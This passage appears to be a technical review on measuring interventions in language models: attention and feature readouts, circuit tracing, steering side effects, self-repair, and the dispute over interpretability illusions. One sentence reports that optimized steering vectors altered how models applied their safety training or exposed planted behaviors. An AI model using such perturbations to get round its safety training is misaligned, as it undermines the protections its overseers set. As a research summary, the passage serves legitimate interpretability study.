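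Kissane and colleagues arrived at this by ablating learned features one at a time and inspecting the three that most affected the logit difference. They then patched the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2, using sentences with different names and with extra text before S1 and between S1 and S2. As long as the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and", 93% of the logit difference remained. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained. This is good evidence against the distance hypothesis, although the 43% may mean that the signal does not depend entirely on "and". Both the original description and the revision are based on measurements of the model's output.

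In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) measured effects on attention instead of outputs. For each attention weight they wanted to explain, they split the head's input into contributions from earlier components along particular directions. They then removed the most influential contributions until the weight fell below a threshold. Repeating this for earlier heads produced circuits that overlap strongly with those found by path patching.

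Franco and colleagues found that name mover 9.9 receives different signals depending on the order of the names. When the indirect object comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, writes a signal at "to" that matches this mark, and the match makes 9.9 attend to "Kelly". When the indirect object comes first, the signals reflect more general features of sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and they call them suggestive rather than conclusive.

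If the descriptions are right, the keys at IO carry task-specific information, although Wang and colleagues assumed they did not and so studied only the queries. The label "S-inhibition" may also be too narrow. Attention weights sum to one, so a head can attend less to "Jack" either by lowering the score for "Jack" or by raising the score for "Kelly". The attention weights measured in 2022 could not distinguish these two cases, though the scores before the softmax could.

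### Which steps used the output

Wang and colleagues selected all 26 heads by their effect on the logit difference and used the same measure to validate the circuit. The attention patterns, the tests on random tokens and the copy scores did not depend on the model's answers, but they did not measure the effect of an intervention. The change in the name movers' attention is the clearest internal readout in the study because it measured the effect of an intervention without depending on the model's answers.

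That readout is also unusually easy to interpret. An attention weight refers to a position in the prompt, and the researchers knew which word was there because they had written the sentence, so they knew what "attention to S1" meant without studying the model's behavior. They did rely on behavior to choose those three heads out of 144, because the name movers had stood out by their effect on the logits.

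The later tracing method from Franco and colleagues depends less on the model's output. It explains each attention weight without using the model's prediction, but it still starts with the components that directly affect the logit of the right answer.

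## Measuring effects on learned features and whole activation vectors

An attention weight is easy to interpret because it corresponds to a position in the prompt, but attention weights cover only part of what a transformer computes. To measure an intervention's effect on the rest, a researcher can read the value of a learned feature, which is a single number, or compare the whole activation vector with its original value. The feature's value depends on the dictionary that defines it. Comparing whole vectors avoids that dependence but requires choosing a distance metric, and different metrics can rank the same interventions differently.

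### A replacement model built from features

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, developed a way to map how features affect one another. They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Their dictionary is a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from features, while a transcoder uses features to predict an MLP's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Training minimizes the squared difference between the predicted and actual MLP outputs, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest dictionary for the research model has 10 million features and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with about 88 features active on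 an average token. The largest for Haiku has 30 million features and an error of 21.7%.

The replacement model is the original network with the dictionary's predictions in place of its MLPs. The research model's replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers chose prompts whose next token the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model is too inaccurate to explain a particular prediction, so they also build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They add back the dictionary's errors on that prompt as constants, and they freeze the attention patterns and the denominators of the rescaling steps. The local model then has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on that prompt.

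This agreement holds by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may diverge elsewhere.

Freezing makes the interactions between features linear. If a is the activation of feature s, and w is the weight connecting s to a later feature t, then s contributes a·w to t's input. In an attribution graph, each such contribution is an edge, and the nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error constants and the logits. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the logits. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses 20% of the explained behavior. The output therefore helps determine which internal states researchers examine, as it did for the heads in the indirect-object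 circuit.

The edges describe interactions in the local replacement model. The researchers hypothesize that the original network has the same interactions, and they test this by intervening on the original network.

### Ablating one feature and reading another

The main test is called constrained patching:

1. Run the original network on the prompt and compute the feature activations.
2. Change one feature's activation, for example to zero, and work out how this alters the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers.
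3. Hold the MLP outputs in that range at the altered values, keep all attention patterns at their original values, and let the later layers run.
4. Apply the dictionary's encoder to the resulting residual stream and read the later features.

The original network does the computation after the intervention. The dictionary serves only to make the change and to read the result.

One of their examples is the prompt "calc: 36+59=", for which Haiku's graph has separate paths for the last digit of the sum and for its approximate size. The researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6. This suppressed the later features for "6 plus 9" and for a sum ending in 5, but left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98 instead of 95. The answer alone suggests that the intervention did not affect the tens digit, but the feature measurements also show which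 intermediate steps changed.

Measuring effects on features can also show whether two groups of features act in parallel or in a chain. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", ablating either the features for Michael Jordan or the features for "sport" had a large effect on the logit for "basketball", so the two groups look alike when measured at the output. But ablating one group had a comparatively small effect on the other, so neither seems to act mainly through the other.

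To test the graphs more systematically, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded the relative change in each later feature. They compared these changes with the influence that the graph implies. To compute the influence, they take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence over paths of every length is

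B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. If X supplies half of Y's input and Y supplies 0.4 of Z's, for example, the path from X through Y to Z contributes 0.2.

The Spearman correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 when they are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. The graphs are therefore fairly good at identifying which later features an ablation will affect most. The correlation is a weaker test of how well they predict the sizes of the effects, and it doesn't test the signs at all, because both quantities are absolute values. A link that is excitatory in the graph could be inhibitory in the network without lowering the correlation.

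Part of the agreement also comes from how the experiment works. Suppose feature A excites B and B excites C. The edge from A to B is a fixed linear effect, and the experiment freezes the same attention patterns as the graph does, so reducing A will almost automatically reduce B. The authors acknowledge that such direct effects are "nearly forced" to agree with the graph. Checking whether C also falls is more informative, because A affects C only indirectly. The 0.72 covers both direct and indirect effects, so it probably overstates how well the graphs predict the indirect ones.

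Freezing attention also leaves some effects out of both the graph and the test. When "Aunt" appears again in a text that earlier mentioned "Aunt Sally", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but omits the induction step, in which heads attend to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. An ablation that would otherwise change where those heads attend can't do so when the experiment holds attention fixed.

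### Comparing whole vectors in the two models

Feature readouts only cover what the dictionary captures. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also compared entire activations, by making the same perturbation in the local replacement model and in the original. At each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations to get the change in each model. Let Δ be the change in the original and Δ′ the change in the replacement. Two standard ways of comparing them are

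cosine similarity = (Δ′ · Δ) / (‖Δ′‖ ‖Δ‖)

normalized squared error = ‖Δ′ − Δ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of Δ. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, while the error depends on length as well.

One layer after the perturbation, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized error about 0.4. (A breakdown in the appendix puts the cosine at around 60–80%.) These two numbers are less independent than they look. If r is the length of Δ′ divided by the length of Δ, then

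normalized squared error = 1 + r² − 2r · (cosine similarity)

When the two changes are equally long, a cosine of 0.8 gives an error of exactly 0.4. The changes then point about 37 degrees apart, and the difference between them is 63% as long as the change the replacement should have reproduced.

The discrepancy grows over further layers. The direction of the predicted change gradually becomes less accurate, but its length can become drastically wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The authors suspect that the frozen rescaling steps are the cause, because these steps respond to the size of the residual stream in the original network but not in the local replacement.

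The case studies could work well despite these errors because they usually test a much coarser prediction, namely whether perturbing a whole group of features makes other groups go up or down. The researchers also typically tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values before the model's prediction changed, which makes an unnatural internal state more likely. A graph is therefore more trustworthy about which features interact over a few layers than about how strongly a change spreads through the whole network.

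### Counting a steering vector's side effects

The circuit-tracing tests begin with a hypothesis about particular features, but a researcher can also intervene and count how many later features the intervention disturbs. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, did this for steering, which means adding a vector to a network's activations to change its behavior.

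Duan took 300 features in each of four models and added each feature's direction, with a strength of 1, to the residual stream at the last token. A second sparse autoencoder at a later layer supplied a fixed panel of frequently active features. The side-effect count is the number of panel features whose activation changed by more than 0.05, averaged over a range of texts.

The aim was to predict these side effects before steering, using measures including how closely a feature's direction resembles those of other features, how often it is active alongside them, and how strongly its direction affects the logits. This should work because, for a small steering vector d, the change in a later feature is approximately the dot product of d with that feature's gradient, so a direction that overlaps with many gradients will move many features.

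Duan fitted a regression on some features and tested it on others. Duan then used the regression's predictions to choose "clean" and "messy" features, and steered with them on new texts.

| Model | Layer steered → layer read | Rank correlation, predicted and measured count | Side effects per unit of logit change, clean vs. messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 8 → 10 | 0.56 | 3.49 vs. 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 4 → 5 | 0.61 | 0.68 vs. 0.71 |
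| Gemma-2-2B | 12 → 16 | 0.38 | 0.43 vs. 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 → 20 | 0.63 | 0.21 vs. 0.28 |

The counts were moderately predictable, but the best single predictor differed between models. The differences in the last column were statistically significant except in Pythia. Llama's difference is the most convincing because it remained significant after correction for multiple tests and the two groups changed the logits by similar amounts. GPT-2's difference was not significant after the strictest correction.

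The last column depends partly on the output. Duan divides the side-effect count by the length of the change in the logits, so that a feature doesn't look clean merely because it does very little. As a result, a feature that moves ten panel features and changes the logits by 5 scores 2, while one that moves six and changes them by 1 scores 6, although it disturbed fewer features. In Pythia, the total change in the panel was slightly larger for the clean group than for the messy group (0.581 vs. 0.549, not a significant difference), but the clean group still had the lower ratio because it changed the logits more.

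The raw counts avoid this problem. In GPT-2, steering moved an average of 12.1 panel features in the clean group and 15.1 in the messy group. The KL divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities shifted, rounded to 0.000 in both groups. The panel therefore showed differences that would have been very hard to see in the model's predictions.

A raw count still depends on the panel and the threshold. A panel of frequently active features can't detect a change in a rare one, and a change of 0.05 may be large for one feature and negligible for another. The count also includes any later feature that the steering was supposed to move, so calling all of it "side effects" somewhat overstates them when the vector works as intended.

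### Perturbations trained to change later activations

Whole-vector readouts don't require a panel. Mack and Turner's 2024 post *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* uses one as a training objective. The method searches for a vector θ that, when added at an early layer, changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. For a single prompt, this amounts to

maximize Σₜ ‖zₜ(θ) − zₜ(0)‖ᵖ, subject to ‖θ‖ = R

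where zₜ(θ) is the later activation at token position t with the vector added, and zₜ(0) is the activation without it. R fixes the length of the vector, since otherwise a longer vector could keep increasing the score. The exponent p is usually 2, and larger values concentrate the change on fewer positions. Training starts from a random vector and follows the gradient. Different starting points can lead to different solutions, and the researcher can also require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones.

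The objective doesn't refer to the model's output or to any particular behavior. The hope was that directions with an unusually large downstream effect for their length would be ones the network uses. This isn't guaranteed, because a trained vector might exploit a sensitivity that no ordinary input triggers.

The control was a random vector of the same length. Random vectors usually left the model's response unchanged or only rephrased it, whereas some trained vectors produced fluent and substantially different text. According to the post, random vectors did not seem to produce meaningfully different responses at any length, though it calls this a "subjective impression" and not a measured comparison. This observation matters because a trained vector by design causes a larger downstream change than a random one of equal length.

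Trained vectors often did little too. Of 32 vectors trained on one prompt, most only made the model rephrase its usual answer, although each had been optimized to cause a large internal change. In one of the more striking successes, a vector trained on a single arithmetic prompt made a small model write out its reasoning, and the model's accuracy on other problems of the same kind rose from 11% to 63%. Other vectors changed how models applied their safety training or revealed behaviors that researchers had planted.

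Mack and Turner found these vectors without using the output, but learned what each one did by reading the text the model produced. The distance at the later layer could show a large change, but not that the change made the model write out its reasoning.

A cheaper method uses the Jacobian between the two layers. This is a matrix J whose entries give the rate at which each number in the later activation changes with each number in the earlier one. For a small θ,

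z(θ) − z(0) ≈ Jθ

J's top right singular vector is the vector θ of a given length that makes Jθ longest. Each later right singular vector makes Jθ longest among vectors of that length perpendicular to the earlier ones. A researcher can find several at once, without training each one, by repeatedly multiplying trial vectors by J and its transpose and rescaling them.

Ayyub and Strand (2026) reported in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* that this takes roughly 15 forward passes for each pair of layers. They compared it with Mack and Turner's method on seven evaluations of a 14-billion-parameter model. The two performed similarly when scored by the logits of the first token, but Mack and Turner's trained vectors had a modest advantage when a language model judged longer responses. Both methods steered the model more strongly than a standard method that derives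 vectors from contrasting prompts. The linear approximation therefore seems to capture much of what the more compute-intensive search finds, at least on these tests, where both scores measured the model's outputs.

Later activations can also serve as a target when training a dictionary. A sparse autoencoder normally learns to reconstruct the activation at its own layer. One alternative is to insert the reconstruction into the network and penalize the changes it causes in later layers. Ameisen and colleagues mention dictionaries that take downstream activations into account among recent attempts to improve on the standard training. In principle, such a dictionary could leave out details that have no effect on later layers. But training it still requires choosing a measure of how much a later activation has changed.

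### Choosing a distance

Suppose a later activation is (20, 0, 0). Across ordinary inputs, its three coordinates have standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The network's output score is twice the second coordinate. Patch P adds 5 to the first coordinate, patch Q adds 2 to the second, and patch R adds 0.5 to the third.

| Distance | Formula | P | Q | R | Uses the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
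| Euclidean | ‖Δ‖ | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | No |
| Cosine | 1 − cosine similarity of old and new activation | 0 | 0.005 | 0.0003 | No |
| Variance-scaled | √Σ(Δᵢ/σᵢ)² | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | No |
| Output-weighted | absolute value of g · Δ | 0 | 4 | 0 | Yes |

Here Δ is the change, σᵢ is the standard deviation of coordinate i, and g = (0, 2, 0) is the gradient of the output score. P is the largest change by Euclidean distance and R is the largest by variance-scaled distance, but neither affects the output.

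**Euclidean distance** is the simplest measure, and Mack and Turner use it in their objective. Coordinates with large values can dominate it. It is also hard to compare across layers because, as Ameisen and colleagues note, the residual stream grows roughly exponentially with depth in many models. A change of length 5 could be large in an early layer and minor in a late one.

**Cosine distance** doesn't depend on the activations' length. This partly suits the architecture, because the rescaling steps also remove most information about the stream's overall size. But when the original activation is long, a real change can look tiny. In the example, Q is the only change that matters to the output and also the largest by this measure, but its distance is only 0.005. It ranks first by coincidence, since cosine distance doesn't depend on what later layers use.

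**Variance-scaled distance** measures the change in each coordinate relative to how much that coordinate normally varies. A fuller version also accounts for correlations between coordinates. Scaling gives the distance a natural unit, but the result depends on which inputs are used to estimate normal variation. Scaling also gives great weight to directions that barely vary, so a large distance may indicate an unusual activation more than an important change.

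**Output-weighted distance** discards changes that have no immediate effect on the chosen score. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) use this kind of weighting to find which features matter for a task such as choosing between "is" and "are". They estimate a feature's effect by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient of an output measure, such as the difference between the two words' log probabilities. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes. They found the estimate accurate for most components but too low for some early ones, so for those they averaged the gradient over ten points between the old and new activations.

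Weighting by the output solves the problem of ignored directions, but it makes the measurement depend on the output, even at an internal layer. The measurement also depends on which output score supplies the gradient. A change that doesn't affect the choice between "is" and "are" might affect the next sentence. A researcher could instead weight a change at layer 10 by its effect on layer 20, using the Jacobian between them. This removes the dependence on the output, but the researcher then needs a way to measure distance at layer 20.

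### When the output is itself an activation vector

So far, the output has been easier to interpret than the internal states because each logit corresponds to a token by design. A vision encoder instead returns a vector for each image patch and often one for the whole image. Other systems use these vectors to classify or retrieve images. Measuring an effect at the encoder's output therefore requires a distance between vectors, just as it does at a hidden layer.

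Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, worked with two such encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points learn different features, and researchers often match features whose directions are similar. Li tested whether ablating a feature and ablating its match have the same effect. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the two changes in the encoder's output, the output error is

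Σ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ‖δ₁‖²

summed over a set of images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two effects is at most half as long as the first effect.

Li tested 2,560 pairs in each of three settings, and 12%, 41% and 70% passed. No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random directions. Dividing by the size of the first effect removes the units, but the researcher still has to choose the threshold. In the setting where 12% passed, 7.5% would have passed with a threshold of 0.1 and 16.3% with a threshold of 0.5.

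Li also applied the same formula at the edited layer, where it compares what the two ablations remove before any later layer has responded. This comparison's predictions of which pairs would pass were wrong in only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 cases per setting. Li added it after seeing the main results, but it also did well on new images and newly sampled features. Running the rest of the network therefore added little for most pairs.

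At least one pair of features was a persistent exception. On a set of images that had not been used to select the pair, its error was 0.178 at the edited layer and 0.451 at the output. The two ablations removed similar vectors, but the later layers responded to them differently. Most of the discrepancy was already present before the encoder's final normalization, where the error was 0.408.

The output error may not be the better measure of whether the two ablations are equivalent, because it gives every direction of the output vectors equal weight, while a classifier that uses them might ignore the directions in which the two effects differ. Li also measured the effects on the single vector that represents the whole image, since a classifier or retrieval system would typically receive this vector. Judged by those effects, the comparison at the edited layer was wrong in 44 to 93 cases per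 setting.

A researcher could attach a classifier to the encoder and measure the classifier's logits, which have fixed meanings. The encoder's output would then be an internal activation of a larger network, so measuring it would count as an internal measurement instead of an output measurement, even though the encoder had not changed.

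## When later activations and outputs disagree

An intervention can change a later activation without changing the output, as happened to b in the small network with g = 0. It can also change the output exactly as predicted while giving an intermediate activation a value that no ordinary input produces. A researcher who measures only the output will not distinguish the first case from an intervention that changed no later activations, or the second from one that kept them within their ordinary range.

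If two cases have the same outputs but different readings of a later activation, the readings carry information that the tested outputs lack. A researcher can establish this just by comparing numbers, but knowing what the information is about requires interpreting the activation.

### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the eight backup name movers took over.

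Before the knockout, four of the eight backup name mover heads already behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, one attended mostly to the first "John" and copied it, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. The label "backup name mover" therefore describes what these heads do after the knockout, but fits only about half of them before it.

In the small network with g = −0.5, the effects of a through b and c similarly cancelled at y. Reading b shows that something changed, but so does patching only one route and measuring y. An effect that is absent from one output measurement can therefore appear in another. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads this way, by measuring the logit difference under a second set of interventions.

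*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model. The researchers used prompts that require a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and computed two numbers for every attention module and MLP. The direct effect is what the module's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. The ablation effect is how far that logit falls when the module's output is replaced with its value on another prompt.

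If the final rescaling stays fixed, the direct effects add up to the logit, apart from the embedding's contribution. Let Dₗ be the direct effect of module l in the intact network and D̃ₗ its direct effect after the ablation of module k. Then

change in logit = (D̃ₖ − Dₖ) + Σ (D̃ₗ − Dₗ)

where the sum covers the modules that come after k. Suppose the ablation removes a direct effect of 3, and the direct effects of later modules rise by 2.5 in total. The logit then falls by only 0.5.

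McGrath and colleagues expected the ablation effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation might also break later modules. For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller. In one example they traced, ablating the layer 18 attention module substantially increased the direct effect of the layer 20 attention module, while other attention modules barely changed. Many later MLPs lowered the logit less after the ablation than before it.

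Wang and colleagues suspected that compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* reports compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

The output can also recover without any other component responding. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) attributes part of the recovery to the final rescaling step. Suppose the residual stream is (6, 8), the rescaling divides it by its length of 10, and a logit equals the first coordinate of the result, 0.6. A head that wrote (3, 4) has a direct effect of 0.3. Without that head, the stream is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the logit is still 0.6. This looks like complete compensation in the logit, but the other components' outputs have not changed. Measuring those outputs would distinguish this case from a backup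 head taking over.

A third explanation is that later layers were already opposing the ablated component. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compares what different layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, neighboring layers partly cancelled each other on ordinary text, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between their contributions. If the two contributions are equally long, the later layer removes a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. The paper also reports that a layer corrects more when the preceding layer contributes more, so ablating a layer would also remove some of the correction. If it removed all of it, the stream would change by only 0.8 of the ablated layer's contribution in that direction, even without any backup.

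This resembles the fixed opposition that Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu proposed. But Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2, so it probably doesn't explain the backup name movers. The pattern is still a reason to be cautious about internal readouts taken one layer after an intervention, since the next layer may remove part of the change.

The 5% drop alone is consistent with either the name movers doing nothing or other heads taking over their role. Measurements of individual heads rule out the first explanation, but they don't show that the damaged network restored everything the name movers provided. McGrath and colleagues measured later layers in units of a logit, which showed that layer 20 restored support for the answer, but not whether it also restored features that the missing layer would have supplied. Comparing the whole activation vector with its value without the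 intervention would help settle this, although it wouldn't identify the restored features.

### A patch that works by the wrong route

When later components compensate for an intervention, the output may not show its effect. A patch can also produce the predicted output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use, which makes a false explanation look correct.

This problem arises when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole activation. Let a be the activation on the destination input, a′ the activation on the source input, and v a vector of length 1. The patched activation is

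a + ((a′ − a) · v) v

The patched activation has the source's value along the direction v and the destination's values in every perpendicular direction. Distributed alignment search, a common method for finding v, trains v so that the patch changes the output as if some variable had changed, such as the order of two names.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda give an example with three hidden values:

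h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network copies its input to its output (y = x). The value h₁ is called disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on y. The value h₂ is called dormant because it could affect y but is always zero. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

Now suppose the patch uses v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant directions and has no h₃ component. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 changes h from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced h₃. The patch used the difference in h₁ between the two inputs to set h₂ to 2, a value it never takes on ordinary inputs, and left h₃ at 1.

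This effect can occur in many ways in an MLP. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity are disconnected from its output. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction on the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and another on the residual stream just after that layer. Both sites lie between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. They then swapped activations along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names.

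| Patched activation | Decrease in logit difference | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction, MLP neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All neurons in the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction, residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

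A decrease of 100% would make the two names equally likely on average. For the residual stream, a direction counted as disconnected if it did not affect the name movers' queries. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but almost none of the residual-stream direction's effect. Replacing the entire MLP activation slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer.

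The paper also measured how much the MLP wrote along the direction in the residual stream that most shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. Normally, this amount depended only weakly on the order of the names. After the patch, it depended strongly on the order, with the opposite sign. The patch had therefore made the MLP write a signal that it doesn't normally write at that strength.

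This result depends on where the researchers measured. If they had recorded the name movers' attention instead, they would probably have seen it shift as predicted, because the false signal enters the direction these heads normally use. Measuring inside the network helped because they measured before the false route joined the ordinary one and compared the reading with its values on ordinary inputs.

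### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such directions exist but deny that they are illusions. Several of these authors developed distributed alignment search.

Part of their argument is that the small network has more than one reasonable description. Let p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₁ − h₂. Since 2h₂ = p − q, the same network computes

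y = p − q + h₃

On ordinary inputs p, q and h₃ all equal x, so y = x − x + x. In this description, the patch changes p from 1 to 5 and leaves q at 1, so y = 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. Two copies of the input normally cancel and the patch changes only one of them, so nothing here is disconnected or dormant. Makelov and colleagues concede that their labels are artificial in the small network, and that the GPT-2 result is compatible with two cancelling signals in the MLP.

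They still consider cancellation the less likely explanation. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so such a direction can exist regardless of what the MLP learned. They also argue that almost any MLP between two communicating components will contain a direction like this, and it would be surprising if all of them took part in the task. These are good arguments about MLPs in general, but they don't rule out cancellation in a particular one.

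Wu and colleagues also object to the test that removes the disconnected part of a direction. For the direction (0, 0, 1), which patches only h₃, removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The direction therefore fails the test, even though it is the only one that Makelov and colleagues consider plainly faithful.

That figure depends on using the leftover vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patching for vectors of length 1, and after rescaling to that length the output is 5. (Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this calculation it makes the loss smaller.) The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, and 2.6 without rescaling, so the test can't identify h₃ as the better direction either way. With a single output, only one direction of h affects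 y, and removing the disconnected part always leaves a multiple of that direction. An MLP with 768 outputs doesn't have this limitation, and in GPT-2 the test did separate the two trained directions.

The two groups also disagree about whether the MLP patch worked. Wu and colleagues consider it a failure to find anything because it changed only 4.2% of predictions. They point out that lowering a probability from 50.5% to 50.25% also halves the logit difference, with no visible consequence. The effect in GPT-2 was larger than in that example. The model normally favors the right name by about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1, and a 46.7% decrease in the logit difference would bring the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is substantial for one component, since three such components could reverse the answer.

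In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained directions that made a larger model, GPT-2 XL, give a different answer to a factual question. The effect again disappeared without the disconnected part. Wu and colleagues reply that each direction was fitted to and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may only transfer an answer. This objection to the factual experiment is fair, but it doesn't apply to the experiment on names, which used held-out names and sentence templates.

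Wu and colleagues also argue that variation in activations across inputs cannot establish causal claims, because an activation can track a concept closely without affecting behavior. This weakens one piece of the evidence, the comparison of how much the two parts of the MLP direction vary on ordinary sentences. It is a weaker objection to the measurement of the MLP's output before and after the patch, because that measures the effect of an intervention.

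In their own search, Wu and colleagues changed 70% of predictions with a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% with one in the MLP. They therefore agree with Makelov and colleagues about where a patch can reliably swap the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues establish that a predicted change in the output is not enough to show that a patched direction normally carries the variable, while Wu and colleagues establish that a large disconnected part does not rule this out.

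The internal readout supports the narrower conclusion, which both sides could accept, that the patch put the MLP into a state it doesn't reach on either version of the sentence. The readout can't show whether the MLP normally carries two cancelling signals about the names or no relevant signal. The researchers could interpret the direction they measured only because they already knew what the name movers do.

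### Divergence that does and doesn't matter

The patched MLP is an example of an off-distribution state, an activation that no ordinary input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Grant and colleagues, examines when such states undermine an explanation.

A change v to an activation x is harmless to a later computation ψ if ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x under study. This holds, for example, if the next matrix maps v to zero, or if later layers use only the sign of a number and v changes it from 0.3 to 4. If ψ is the whole computation from x to the output, a harmless change leaves the output the same but may still alter a layer in between. A researcher who reads that layer will detect a real difference, which could invalidate a claim about the layer but not one about the output.

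Grant and colleagues then construct a network in which the divergence does matter. Four input values feed three units, each of which outputs zero if its total input is negative. The units' outputs sum to a score, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two ordinary states. To turn a B state into an A state, they add the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which is a common way to construct an intervention.

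| State | Four input values | Three units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B1 patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B2 patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

Both patches produce a score that an ordinary A state also has, so the intervention looks successful at the output in both cases. The difference between them appears in the units. Patched B1 gets its score from the third unit, which is zero in every ordinary state. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. Patched B2 also starts from unnatural input values, but its three units match those of A1 exactly, so its divergence disappears within one layer.

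### Changes that appear only in other contexts

A hidden pathway can have consequences that the tested inputs don't reveal. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a number c that represents the context and with a third class, C. If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the three units, the class scores are

A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B = 0.25

C = u₃ + c − 1

The highest score wins, and A wins a tie with B. For patched B1, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. When c = 0, the network predicts A, as the researchers intended. When c = 1, it predicts C. No ordinary state would lead to C when c = 1, because u₃ would be zero and C would need c above 1.25 to win. The researchers call this a dormant behavioral change because it has no visible effect in some contexts but changes the output in others.

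If a researcher tests only contexts where c is below 0.75, the intervention will appear to work in every output. But the third unit's value will be 0.5 in each of those tests instead of its ordinary 0, so the internal readout contains information that the tested outputs lack. The researcher can notice this without a label by comparing the unit's value with a record of its ordinary values.

The researcher can't tell from the reading that the unit promotes class C without examining the later weights or trying larger values of c. In a real network, the record of ordinary values is also only a sample, so a unit that was inactive on 10,000 texts might be active on a rare kind of text that nobody included. An unusual reading is therefore a good reason for further tests, but it doesn't establish whether the intervention will cause harm, or what kind.

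Grant and colleagues note that researchers can't test every context, and they recommend testing each intervention in varied ones. They also recommend reporting how far patched activations diverge from ordinary ones, unless the difference has no effect on the later computation.

### Keeping patched states close to ordinary ones

Their proposed remedy adds a penalty to distributed alignment search. For each patch, the researcher works out which values the variables should have afterwards, such as "the repeated name comes first". The researcher then finds ordinary inputs with those values and averages their activations. If ĥ is the patched activation and h* is this average, the penalty is

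L = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ · (cosine similarity of ĥ and h*)

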